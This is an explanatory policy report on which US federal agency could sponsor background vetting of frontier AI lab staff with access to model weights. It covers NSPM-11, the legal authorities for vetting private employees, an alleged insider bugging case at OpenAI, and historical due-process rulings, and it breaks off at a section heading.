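# Which US agency could sponsor security vetting of frontier AI lab staff

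## What does it mean for an agency to sponsor the vetting of AI lab staff?

Frontier AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, has the model, so the people who can access the weights are a security concern. Some officials and researchers want the US government to help vet these people, which means checking their backgrounds and connections to judge whether to trust them with sensitive access.

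The government's vetting systems process data on millions of federal employees and contractor staff, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. But the government does not ordinarily vet people who work for a private company on that company's own products, as most lab staff do. To vet them, it would need an agency to act as sponsor, which means requesting the checks, stating the reason for them, taking responsibility for the programme and in most cases paying. The idea has some official backing. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in national security, lists help with personnel vetting among possible partnerships with AI companies.

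Two hypothetical engineers work at the same lab, one a US citizen and the other a foreign national. Both have access to model weights and consent to vetting. Neither works on a classified contract, which is a government contract that requires access to classified information.

### From questionnaire to continuous vetting

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13764* (2017), which rewrote much of Executive Order 13467, defines vetting to include every step from deciding that a position calls for a check to reassessing the person years later. An agency first assesses how much harm someone in the position could do to national security, which determines how deep the investigation goes. It also looks for an existing investigation or decision that it could rely on.

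The person then fills in a standard form. For national security positions this has long been Standard Form 86, which runs to more than a hundred pages and asks about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators compare the answers with police, court, credit and other records. For the deeper investigations they also interview the person and people who know them, such as former colleagues and neighbours. An adjudicator reads the file and decides, and someone who gets an unfavourable decision has procedural rights to contest it.

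A favourable decision used to hold until the next periodic reinvestigation, often years away. Continuous vetting, which relies heavily on automated record checks, lets an agency review someone's background at any time. The *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*, one of the government's quarterly progress reports, describes a gradual effort to enrol the entire vetted workforce.

A security clearance, which is a government decision that a person is eligible to see classified information, is only one possible result of vetting. The 2017 order also provides for decisions on whether someone is suitable for a federal job, fit to work as a contractor, eligible for access to federal buildings and computer systems, or eligible for a "sensitive position", which may involve no classified information. Executive Order 12968 of 1995 reserves eligibility for classified access to US citizens, with narrow exceptions,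 so a scheme that required clearances would exclude the foreign engineer before any investigation. A scheme that required only an investigation and a judgement could still consider the engineer, though investigators would find records abroad harder to check.

Labs can also screen people themselves. An employer can confirm identity and work history, search sanctions lists and hire a private firm to investigate further, but it cannot search the government's intelligence files. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) explains that California requires an employer that commissions an investigative report on someone from a third party to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written authorisation and give the person the right to request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these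 requirements can prevent companies from running foreign-influence checks, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

That is an argument for government help, and Just Security suggests that agencies could keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation about access. Existing federal vetting rules have a similar restriction. Under the 2017 order, an agency that receives an investigative file may release it externally only to the person investigated, for due process. The drawback is that a lab might take an engineer off a project because of a recommendation whose basis it cannot examine, which is roughly what the California rights exist to protect people from.

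### Sponsor, investigator, adjudicator, policy-setter

It is easy to picture one agency doing everything, but the ordinary system divides the work.

The sponsor is normally the agency that employs the person or awarded the contract they work on. Individuals cannot apply for a clearance on their own, and a company cannot obtain one for its staff unless a government agency sponsors the request.

The investigator gathers the facts, and for most of the government the investigator is the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department. The 2017 order called for a main investigative service for the whole executive branch and placed it in the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). Executive Order 13869 moved the work to the Defense Department in 2019. Lab staff would join DCSA's queue. GAO found that the average time for an initial Top Secret clearance rose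 between fiscal years 2022 and 2025.

The adjudicator uses those facts to decide whether to trust the person. Many agencies adjudicate their own cases using DCSA's investigations, but DCSA both investigates and adjudicates cases for military personnel and most cleared contractors. When an agency is judging a contractor's fitness rather than eligibility for a clearance, the agency head has discretion over the criteria but must give due regard to OPM's rules.

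Two officials set and oversee vetting policy. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, is the Security Executive Agent and is responsible for policy covering the national security workforce. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, is the Suitability and Credentialing Executive Agent and is responsible for policy covering everyone else, including people in "public trust" positions, which carry responsibility but no national security designation. Both descriptions come from the August 2026 progress report, *Personnel Vetting QPR (FY26 Q3)*. GAO traces the OPM director's role to section 2.4(b) of Executive Order 13467 as amended.

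So an agency that has never carried out a background investigation could still sponsor a vetting programme for labs. It could have DCSA investigate and then adjudicate by standards that Clayton or Kupor had approved. But the agency itself would have to supply the reason for the vetting and the legal authority to act on it. It is unclear which of the two officials would set the standards, because a lab engineer's job is not a federal position and usually doesn't involve classified information.

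Vetting lab staff would also differ from the ordinary system in who owns the protected material. When an adjudicator turns down a defence contractor's employee, the government withholds its own secrets from that person. Model weights belong to the lab, so an unfavourable finding about either engineer would be advice the lab could ignore, unless a statute, regulation or contract gave it force.

### Why most lab staff fall outside the system

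A classified contract provides nearly everything needed to start the vetting process. The contracting agency has work that requires access to secrets, the company has named people to do it, and the agency can say exactly why it needs to trust them. Without a contract, no agency has declared a need for vetting, so nothing starts the process.

The wording of the orders follows the same pattern. They cover people who do, or want to do, work "for or on behalf of the executive branch", plus anyone who "otherwise interacts with the executive branch such that the individual must undergo vetting". The second phrase seems to apply only when something else already makes vetting compulsory, which makes it narrower than it looks. A sensitive position must also be "within or in support of" a department or agency. The two engineers are training a commercial model and do not fit any of these descriptions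 well, even if they consent to vetting and handle something valuable. A colleague with no access to the weights could hold a Top Secret clearance for a small government project.

Nobody serious proposes to investigate every employee of a lab. The staff in question are those who can copy model weights, use unreleased models or disable a model's safeguards, the controls that keep it from giving dangerous help. Just Security proposes matching the scrutiny to the access:

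- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists.
- People who query unreleased models, or who test models for help with weapons or cyberattacks, would go through a review of their substantive foreign contacts: regular travel, continuing relationships, business or financial ties.
- The few who could move raw weights or switch off safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation, with a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and criteria adapted from SEAD-4, the directive that guides clearance decisions. Foreign influence and financial vulnerability are among its factors.

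Many of these people are foreign nationals, although the available figures measure where researchers were born or educated rather than their nationality. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that, as of July 2023, roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated, a group that includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad. It also cites MacroPolo's talent tracker, according to which 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 took their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years before. The labs do not publish their own figures, so nobody outside them can say how many foreign nationals have access to weights.

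The proportion matters because foreign employees may be excluded from work on frontier models if they are not vetted. Administration officials had floated barring foreign employees of US labs from those models, but industry objections kept the idea out of a June executive order, according to reporting by The Information that Just Security relays. A workable vetting scheme could therefore help foreign engineers keep their jobs.

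### The Alfozan case

Insiders have stolen from AI companies. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted a former Google employee whom prosecutors had charged with stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The case that drew attention to lab staff this autumn is less clear and has not yet gone to trial.

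On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, with illegally intercepting oral communications. He had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. According to the complaint, as described in L.A. Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI conference room*, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recorder on 30 September, folded in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a room where executives met and briefed government officials. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan put it there, that he was not authorized to enter the room, and that someone using a chatbot account associated with his wife had asked how to capture audio and encrypt a memory card. They also allege that he exchanged frequent messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family who was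 trying to recruit him for an AI venture, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Agents arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket.

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His first lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character", said his client had booked the flight in advance, and pointed out that prosecutors had charged him with a recording offence and had not accused him of acting as a foreign agent. OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

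At a hearing on 24 November, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them from OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. But a week earlier, prosecutors had told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond and remarked that "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The trial is set for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

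Even if everything in the complaint is true, vetting might not have stopped him. A check at the time of hiring would have turned up degrees from MIT and Berkeley, five years at Meta, permanent residence since 2020 and probably ties to Saudi Arabia. His lawyers count 20 trips there in five years, Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, and he has talked openly about returning one day to work in the Saudi tech industry. An investigator would have asked about all of this. Whether an adjudicator would then have refused him is a guess, because many engineers who work abroad travel home and hope to move back some day, and a rule that rejected everyone who did would come close to the exclusion that vetting is supposed to avoid.

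A programme built around access to weights might also have given him only the lightest check, or none. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* describes him as a product team engineer, and the charge concerns a meeting room. How serious a weakness this is depends on how well a lab separates its secrets. People familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anybody with access to its code could see the details of many unrelated projects. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the weights. If the first account is closer to the truth, many more people are worth vetting than just those who can copy a model.

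Prosecutors say Alfozan planted the device around 28 September 2026, about fourteen months after OpenAI hired him. Continuous vetting is meant to cover that kind of gap, but its automated checks look for things like arrests and debts. The recorder was a microcontroller that sells for $24 on Amazon, and prosecutors drew much of the rest of their account from chatbot prompts and a phone they searched after his arrest. Government intelligence files might have held something about the royal contact, but nothing public indicates whether they did. OpenAI's own security team found the device, and prosecutors allege that a camera the company then installed in the room recorded Alfozan checking behind the television.

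## Has the government already chosen a sponsor?

No agency has publicly taken the job. The government has come closest to assigning it in section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), where President Trump gave four officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" and help them secure the most advanced American AI. The officials are the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The partnerships "may include" six kinds of help, including "assisting with personnel vetting."

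### What section 4(c) settles

Trump's order requires the four officials to develop partnerships, but no partnership has to involve vetting. An agency could comply by offering only the other kinds of help: threat intelligence, joint exercises in which friendly attackers test a system, joint security research, better protection for data centres, and technical support like that given to defence contractors.

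Labs can decline the partnerships, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum describes as an offer to willing companies. In section 3(b), Trump directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but those policies concern matters such as censorship, surveillance and a vendor's ability to switch off AI that the military depends on. Turning down help with vetting would not breach them, although a lab that sells to the Defense Department might feel some pressure to accept.

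Because a partnership needs a willing company, the labs also have some influence over which agency becomes the sponsor. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technology specialists in federal offices, reports that OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency rather than NSA to evaluate frontier models. A lab that doesn't want an intelligence agency examining its models may well not want one vetting its staff either.

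The word "willing" applies only to companies, and nothing in the paragraph requires an employee's agreement. This doesn't affect the two engineers in the worked example, who both consent, but a colleague who refused would have to rely on the lab not to make vetting a condition of the job. Section 4(c) also doesn't distinguish between citizens and foreigners. It refers to vetting, not clearances, so the lab could ask for help with both the foreign engineer and the US citizen.

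The memorandum gives the Commerce Department no role. The Commerce Secretary is not among the fifteen officials Trump addressed it to. The NSA Director isn't on that list either but still has a task under section 4(c), whereas Commerce appears nowhere else in the text. Horizon notes that the department's small role in the White House's June directives surprised some people, because its AI testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already had voluntary agreements with the frontier developers. The omission does not forbid Commerce from helping a lab, but the department would need some other basis for doing so, while the Energy Department, for example, can cite a presidential instruction.

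The heads of Homeland Security, the FBI and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) are on the list of addressees, but section 4(c) gives them no tasks. OPM's main task, which is separate, is to start building a reserve of outside AI experts whom the government can call on.

### Who leads, who is vetted and what happens next

Readers of the memorandum disagree about who section 4(c) puts in charge. Horizon describes the section as a task for NSA's AI Security Center. The law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* and Just Security both describe it as a task for the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence community. They disagree because the phrase "through the AI Security Center" comes straight after "the NSA Director" and could apply to him alone or to all four officials.

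The narrower reading fits the rest of the text better. In section 5(f), the Secretary of War acts "through the NSA Director" while the Director of National Intelligence acts alongside, so the phrase there applies only to the Secretary, the official named just before it. Section 4(c) also requires agencies to "coordinate and deconflict" their dealings with companies "when practicable", which would hardly be necessary if every company dealt with one office. If that is right, there are four possible sponsors and none has priority. Two of them could send the same lab different questionnaires. The President's science adviser must be consulted, but the paragraph gives him no power to choose among the sponsors.

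It is also unclear which companies and staff Trump had in mind. The partnerships are to protect "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies", a phrase the memorandum does not define. A companion executive order from the same month has a more precise category, the "covered frontier model", which the NSA Director assigns with the help of a classified benchmark, but Section 4(c) doesn't use it. The memorandum's definition of the AI "technology stack" includes chips, cloud services and data centres, so "personnel" might extend to a technician who maintains the servers a lab trains its models on, but it might equally mean only a dozen people with access to raw weights.

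"Assisting" is a loose word too. It most naturally means that the lab does the vetting and the government helps, perhaps only a little. An agency might brief a lab's security team on how foreign services recruit engineers, or confirm that an applicant is who he claims to be. Even identity checks would be useful. Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted it and that it expected more of them, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. An agency could also go much further, requesting a full background investigation of each engineer and giving the lab a judgement at the end. Only this larger role would make the agency a sponsor in the full sense, answerable for the programme and its mistakes.

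The memorandum contains no instruction for what happens if an agency investigates the two engineers and concludes that one of them is a risk. The lab could ignore the finding. Section 7(c) rules out any right enforceable against the government, so the engineer could not appeal under the memorandum, and a lab could not go to court to demand the help. Any rules on these points would have to come from other law or from the agreement between the agency and the lab.

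### No new powers and no new money

A president can direct officials to use the powers they have, but he cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated or give officials powers that only Congress can grant. Section 7 reflects both limits. Nothing in the memorandum may "impair or otherwise affect" the authority that the law gives an agency, so the agencies' statutory powers are unchanged. They must carry out the memorandum "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations".

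So each of the four officials needs to find an existing power to vet a private employee and an existing budget to pay for it. The memorandum identifies neither. The statutes it cites deal with information security and definitions, not background investigations.

The orders that govern federal vetting are presidential, so Trump could have gone further without Congress and extended them to people who hold model weights at a private company. NSPM-11 doesn't mention those orders, so they fit the two engineers no better than before.

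An agency can't rely on the previous administration's policy either. President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024, and the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* contains the full text. *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, summarises its priorities as AI safety, security and recruiting talent. Trump rescinded the memorandum and the guidance agencies had issued under it. His fact sheet called it outdated and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and dependence on single vendors. Any work an agency may have begun under Biden's memorandum would now need a different justification.

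### After the deadline

The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. News searches found no announcement since then from any of the four officials of a partnership that includes vetting lab staff. The charges against Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recorder in a conference room, came ten days after the deadline and would have been an obvious occasion to announce one.

The silence is only moderate evidence that nothing has happened. Section 3(d) of the memorandum provides for a classified annex, due by early September, on "sensitive national security issues", and partnerships with labs could be among them. The administration has also been secretive about related work. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of a new process for advanced AI remained confidential. A pilot scheme for a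 few people at one lab could easily have escaped notice, but a programme covering hundreds of engineers would be much harder to keep quiet, because each would have filled in a form and many would have friends at other labs.

The security measures that the labs have described in public are their own. In late November Anthropic told the Financial Times that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk, Constantin reports, and it has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its staff. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. These people know how government investigators think, but they lost access to government files when they left. A former FBI agent at OpenAI cannot look up whether an applicant's business partner appears in an intelligence report.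 Labs can't get that access by hiring former officials, and it is where a sponsor would make the most difference.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, the day after the deadline, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

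Clayton's and Kupor's membership matters because they are the government's two executive agents for vetting, and either might set the standards for lab staff. They now have a regular reason to meet about AI companies. Clayton is also one of the four officials named in section 4(c), so he could offer a lab a partnership, help write the standards for it and recommend the policy behind it. Michael's membership matters less because his part of the Pentagon handles research and engineering, not background investigations.

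None of this makes the Force a sponsor. The White House has not published the Force's charter, but reporters have seen it. According to Hindustan Times's summary of their accounts, the Force is to examine risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services, and consider whether the law should require labs to notify the government of security breaches. Its report is to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. The summary does not list vetting of lab staff. The Force could still consider vetting as part of its work on cybersecurity, because the theft of a model is a security breach whether a hacker or an employee commits it.

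The approach officials have described would favour a voluntary scheme. The Force will rely mainly on industry to manage risk and will recommend improvements under powers the government already has, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Clayton told the Journal he expected mechanisms to develop "in dialogue", as they had in other industries.

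The Force's report is due within 120 days of the announcement, or about 1 February 2027. After that, Wiles can extend the Force's work or move its functions to another agency, according to *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, in which the Croatian outlet N1 cites Politico. A body with such a short guaranteed life could recommend a sponsor but would make a poor one, because a sponsor has to keep checking the engineers and answering their complaints for as long as they have access to the weights. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made a similar but broader criticism, telling CNN that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

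The Justice Department has since formed its own task force, which includes the FBI and acts as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the task force's job as coordinating investigations and litigation and protecting American AI from misuse by foreign states and criminals. That work might lead agents to a dishonest engineer, but it begins with a suspected offence and so differs from vetting, which examines people whom nobody suspects.

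### Who has proposed what

People outside government have thought more about how to vet lab staff than about which agency should do it. In 2024 RAND, a research organisation, published the best-known scale for protecting model weights, which has five security levels. The fifth is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. A group called the SL5 Task Force has drafted a standard for that level, and Just Security reports that the draft combines graduated vetting with monitoring and access controls. If labs followed these benchmarks, a sponsor would probably have to deal only with the small group at the top of the scale, so an agency with little spare money could afford the job.

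The closest thing to a design for federal help is Just Security's own proposal, in which the government keeps sensitive findings and gives the lab only a recommendation about access. The proposal depends on NSPM-11 and repeats the memorandum's list of the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence community without choosing among them. The article also recommends that Congress override California's disclosure rules, but only for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. This suggests that federal help alone would not remove the legal difficulty.

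Leaving the sponsor open causes a problem for this proposal. Just Security treats vetting as one element of a technology control plan, a company's written procedures for deciding who may use export-controlled technology. Commerce's export-control bureau, BIS, publishes the guidance on what such a plan should contain and decides whether a foreign employee needs a licence, but section 4(c) does not name Commerce. Even if the Energy Department or NSA gave a foreign engineer a favourable recommendation, the lab might still have to keep that engineer away from controlled work until BIS ruled on a licence.

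## What legal authority does an agency need to investigate a private employee who consents?

An engineer can invite the government to investigate, but the invitation does not give any agency the power to do it. Federal agencies can act only where the Constitution, a statute or a presidential order allows it, and NSPM-11 left those limits where they were. To sponsor vetting at a lab, an agency would need:

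- a mission that covers the investigation
- permission to collect and keep records about the people it checks
- access to criminal records and other files that someone else holds
- permission to tell the lab what it concluded
- money that it may lawfully spend on the work or recover from the lab

A signed consent form gives an agency most of the permission it needs to share its findings with the lab and some of the access it needs to files. It helps a little with the authority to keep records, but it provides neither a mandate to investigate private employees nor the money to do so.

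### A mission and a filing system

An agency can usually do things its statutes do not mention if they help it carry out the work those statutes assign. An agency that has to protect a technology might therefore argue that vetting the people who handle it is part of protecting it. How far this argument goes depends on how the vetting could affect people. An agency needs little authority to give a lab general advice, but much more to run an investigation that could lead to someone losing a job.

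The Privacy Act of 1974 applies once an agency keeps files it looks up by a person's name or number. Before it starts, the agency must publish a notice in the Federal Register describing whom the files cover, what they contain and who outside the agency may receive them. It must also tell each person it questions what authority it is relying on, what it will do with the answers and what happens if the person refuses. An agency that has already published a notice for clearance files could rely on that notice for lab staff only if they fit its categories. The Paperwork Reduction Act would also require the agency to get approval from the White House budget office before putting the same questions to ten or more people outside the government.

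An agency may keep only information that is relevant and necessary to a purpose that a statute or executive order requires it to accomplish. NSPM-11 is therefore a weak basis for keeping vetting records, because it leaves vetting optional. Its being a memorandum rather than an executive order is probably not a problem, since the Justice Department has long treated presidential directives as equal in legal force whatever their title.

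Consent does help with one restriction. The Privacy Act generally bars agencies from keeping records of how people use their First Amendment rights, such as which political groups they join, unless the person authorises the record.

These protections cover only US citizens and permanent residents. If the foreign engineer in the worked example is on a temporary work visa, the Act protects only the other engineer, although an agency would probably find it simpler to keep one set of files and treat both alike.

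### Criminal records

Section 9101 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Access to criminal history records for national security and other purposes*, requires police forces and courts at every level of government to give a "covered agency" a person's record of arrests, charges, convictions and sentences when it asks. They must include sealed records that local police can use for background checks, and they cannot refuse because state law forbids disclosure.

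Eight bodies are covered by name: the Defense, State, Transportation and Homeland Security departments, OPM, the CIA, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. NSA is covered as part of the Defense Department. Energy and Commerce are not named, so each would have to show that a federal statute authorises it to conduct background investigations, or that one of the government's two executive agents for vetting has delegated that work to it.

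Being a covered agency is only half of the test, because the agency must also want the records for a purpose on a closed list:

- deciding whether someone may see classified information, take up "sensitive national security duties or positions", serve in the armed forces, or hold a position of public trust while working for the government or on a government contract
- assessing the basic suitability or fitness of federal and contractor employees
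- issuing the identity credentials that people need to enter federal buildings and use federal computer systems
- certain aviation checks

An agency would find it hard to fit either engineer into this list. The closest fit is "sensitive national security duties or positions". Until 2015, the list put sensitive positions alongside positions of public trust, in a clause limited to people working for the government or on its contracts. Congress then moved them to a clause without that limit, so an agency could argue that someone who guards model weights at a private company now qualifies. But Congress was probably only tidying the list. Agencies must also make these requests under standards issued by the two executive agents, and the order that defines those officials' roles treats a position as sensitive only if it is within or in support of a federal agency.

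A covered agency must have the person's written consent before it obtains the records, and the consent must be for one of the listed purposes. Consent is therefore an extra condition that protects the person investigated, and the engineers' consent would not authorize an agency with no listed purpose to obtain their records.

Public Law 92-544, a 1972 appropriations act, also allows the FBI to share its records with state and local officials for employment and licensing checks if a state statute authorises the check and the Attorney General approves. California could pass such a statute for people with access to model weights, but the FBI would send the results to a state agency, so there would be no federal sponsor.

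### Telling the lab and paying for the work

The Privacy Act normally stops an agency from disclosing a person's file without written consent, so the citizen's signature would let the agency tell the lab its conclusion. The Act doesn't require the foreign engineer's signature, though an agency would be unwise to proceed without it. Consent permits less sharing of the evidence behind that conclusion. Under section 9101, an agency may pass on criminal-history information only for the listed purposes or for "national security or criminal justice purposes authorized by law", so it would again need a law authorizing its purpose. An engineer also can't consent to the release of the government's classified information.

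The citizen could also ask to see the file. Agencies can normally conceal the identity of a former colleague or neighbour who spoke to investigators in confidence, but the exemption that allows this covers investigations for federal civilian jobs, military service, federal contracts and access to classified information. Vetting an engineer who works on a commercial model fits none of these categories. Unless another exemption applied, such as the one for classified material, the agency might be unable to keep a promise of confidentiality to a source.

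An agency may spend an appropriation only on the purposes for which Congress made it. It can pay another agency to carry out investigations, but only with money it could have used to do the same work itself. A general statute on user fees lets agencies charge for services, but the money goes to the Treasury unless Congress has allowed the agency to keep it. Without that permission, a lab could pay the full cost of vetting both engineers and the sponsor would still have to fund the work from its own appropriation.

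### What the two engineers could open by signing

If an agency has a mission, a budget, and a questionnaire and file notice that are in order, but its only authority over records comes from the engineers' consent, it could get some records immediately but not others.

| Record | US citizen | Foreign national on a temporary visa |
|---|---|---|
| Credit report | Written instructions from the engineer are enough | The same, but the US file may cover only a few years |
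| Bank records | A signed authorisation opens them for up to three months | The same for US accounts |
| Tax returns | The engineer can name the agency as a recipient | The same for US returns |
| University records | The engineer can release them | The same for US universities; others follow their own country's law |
| Criminal records, through section 9101 | Consent is necessary, but the agency also needs a listed purpose | The same, and only for US records |
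| The engineer's own copy of their FBI record | The engineer can request it and hand it over | The same |
| Visa file | Does not apply | Confidential by statute, whatever the engineer signs |
| Intelligence files | The agency that holds them decides | The agency that holds them decides |

With consent alone, an agency could learn a lot about either engineer's debts and income, but a private investigator with the same signatures could learn most of it too. The engineer's own copy of the FBI record is a useful way round section 9101, but it shows only what the FBI held on the day it answered and may omit arrests that local police never reported. Continuous vetting would also be awkward, since the engineers would have to sign a new bank authorisation every three months.

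Access to a foreign engineer's visa file also seems to depend on the agency's mission. The State Department may use visa records only to administer or enforce immigration law and "other laws of the United States". An agency enforcing a statute on access to AI models might be able to see them, but one vetting staff only as a favour to a lab probably could not. Section 9101 also lets a covered agency ask the State Department's office for citizens overseas about a person's dealings with foreign police or intelligence services. This is more useful for vetting citizens, since the office is unlikely to know much about a foreign engineer's life in their home country.

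Neither engineer can consent for anyone else. A questionnaire about foreign contacts will put information about parents, flatmates and business partners into a government file without their consent.

### Greene v. McElroy and secret evidence

Most of the case law concerns people who lost private jobs because of a government judgement about them. One was William Greene, the aeronautical engineer in the Supreme Court case *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). He was general manager of the Engineering and Research Corporation (ERCO), which made equipment for the armed forces. He had worked on a flight simulator and a rocket launcher, and the military had granted him a security clearance three times.

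In 1951 a military board revoked Greene's clearance over his alleged contacts with Communists and Soviet officials in the 1940s. He won on appeal after explaining that the suspect friends were his former wife's and that he had visited embassies to sell ERCO's products. Fifteen months later the Secretary of the Navy reviewed the file, reversed the decision without a hearing and asked ERCO to keep Greene away from classified Navy work. ERCO's contract required it to comply, and it let him go because it had no other work for him. He then worked as a draftsman at an architecture firm, and his salary fell from $18,000 to about $4,400.

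Greene got another hearing a year after he lost the job. The government called no witnesses. The board's members asked one of Greene's witnesses whether Greene's former wife slept on a board "to keep the common touch". They relied on confidential reports that Greene never saw, and they had not met the informants.

The Supreme Court ruled for Greene without holding the procedure unconstitutional. Chief Justice Earl Warren found that neither the President nor Congress had authorised the Defense Department to take away a man's livelihood without letting him confront and cross-examine his accusers. The department pointed to its general powers to run itself and to buy secret equipment, and to laws against leaking secrets, but Warren thought these showed only that Congress knew military secrets existed. He also refused to infer approval from Congress's partial funding of the programme. Funding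 for lab vetting might therefore not make up for a gap in the sponsor's legal authority.

In the same ruling, however, Warren had "no difficulty" finding that the department could run a clearance programme with fair hearings, even though no one had expressly authorised that either. A programme therefore needs more explicit authority the further it departs from ordinary fair procedure.

President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with Executive Order 10865, which expressly authorised a programme for industry and gave employees a qualified right to cross-examine. But the order concerns access to classified information, so it does not help an agency that wants to vet the two engineers.

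Justice Tom Clark dissented, arguing that nobody has a right to see the government's secrets, so the government can withdraw access whenever it likes, even if someone loses a job as a result. That argument would not help an agency that advised a lab against letting an engineer handle model weights, because the government does not own the weights.

### Screening merchant seamen

Unlike Greene, merchant seamen did not work with government secrets or under a government contract, so they are a closer match for lab staff. During the Korean War, Congress passed the Magnuson Act, which let the President make rules to safeguard ships and ports against sabotage. President Truman used it to have the Coast Guard screen the crews of American merchant ships, and nearly 3,800 seamen and dockworkers lost their jobs.

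The Coast Guard sent each seaman it rejected a form letter that gave only the general basis for the decision. He could appeal to a board with one member each from the Coast Guard, management and labour, but the board could only recommend a decision, and its members often knew little more than he did. The chairman of the San Francisco board testified that he did not know who the informants were or whether they had witnessed what they reported. Lawrence Parker and other seamen sued. A district court ordered the Coast Guard to give more detail about the allegations but let it withhold anything that might identify an informant.

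The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, thought this inadequate in *Parker v. Lester* (1955). Judge Walter Pope held that the government could keep security risks off merchant ships but had to give each seaman notice of the case against him and a real opportunity to answer it. The government had warned that informants would stop talking if it could not protect them. Pope accepted that some would, but thought it better for investigators to "suffer some handicap" than for citizens to lose a basic right. He left open whether a new scheme might limit cross-examination of informants to some degree.

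Two of Pope's remarks are relevant to the labs, most of which are in California, within the Ninth Circuit. He held that the seamen's right to follow their occupation deserved protection even if an employer could dismiss them at will, as most American technology companies can dismiss their staff. He also observed that the Constitution guarantees due process to foreigners living lawfully in the United States. That remark was not part of the decision, because the seamen were all citizens, but it rested on Supreme Court precedent and would help the foreign engineer.

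Pope had assumed that the Magnuson Act authorised the screening. Thirteen years later, in *Schneider v. Smith* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court removed most of that legal basis. Schneider was a marine engineer who wanted to return to sea after fifteen years in other trades. The Coast Guard asked him whether he had ever belonged to any of more than 250 organisations, and he admitted to being a former member of the Communist Party. He refused to answer further questions about his attitude to communism and the American form of government, so the Coast Guard stopped processing his application.

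Justice William O. Douglas, writing for the Court, found that Congress had not expressly authorised the President to screen the crews of American merchant ships. The government argued that the power to safeguard ships implied this authority. Douglas disagreed because Congress had addressed acts of sabotage, and he would not read the statute to cover inquiries into what seamen read and believed. Justice Abe Fortas added that Congress could authorise an appropriate screening programme.

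The case suggests that a general duty to protect technology or infrastructure may not authorise every inquiry that serves it. Preventing sabotage at sea was within the Magnuson Act's purpose, but this inquiry was still unauthorised. An agency could reduce the risk of exceeding its authority by asking the two engineers about conduct and connections, such as payments from a foreign government, and not about their opinions. Foreign-influence checks do not always keep to that limit, because questions about contacts abroad can easily lead to questions about political sympathies.

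### Cases that favour the government

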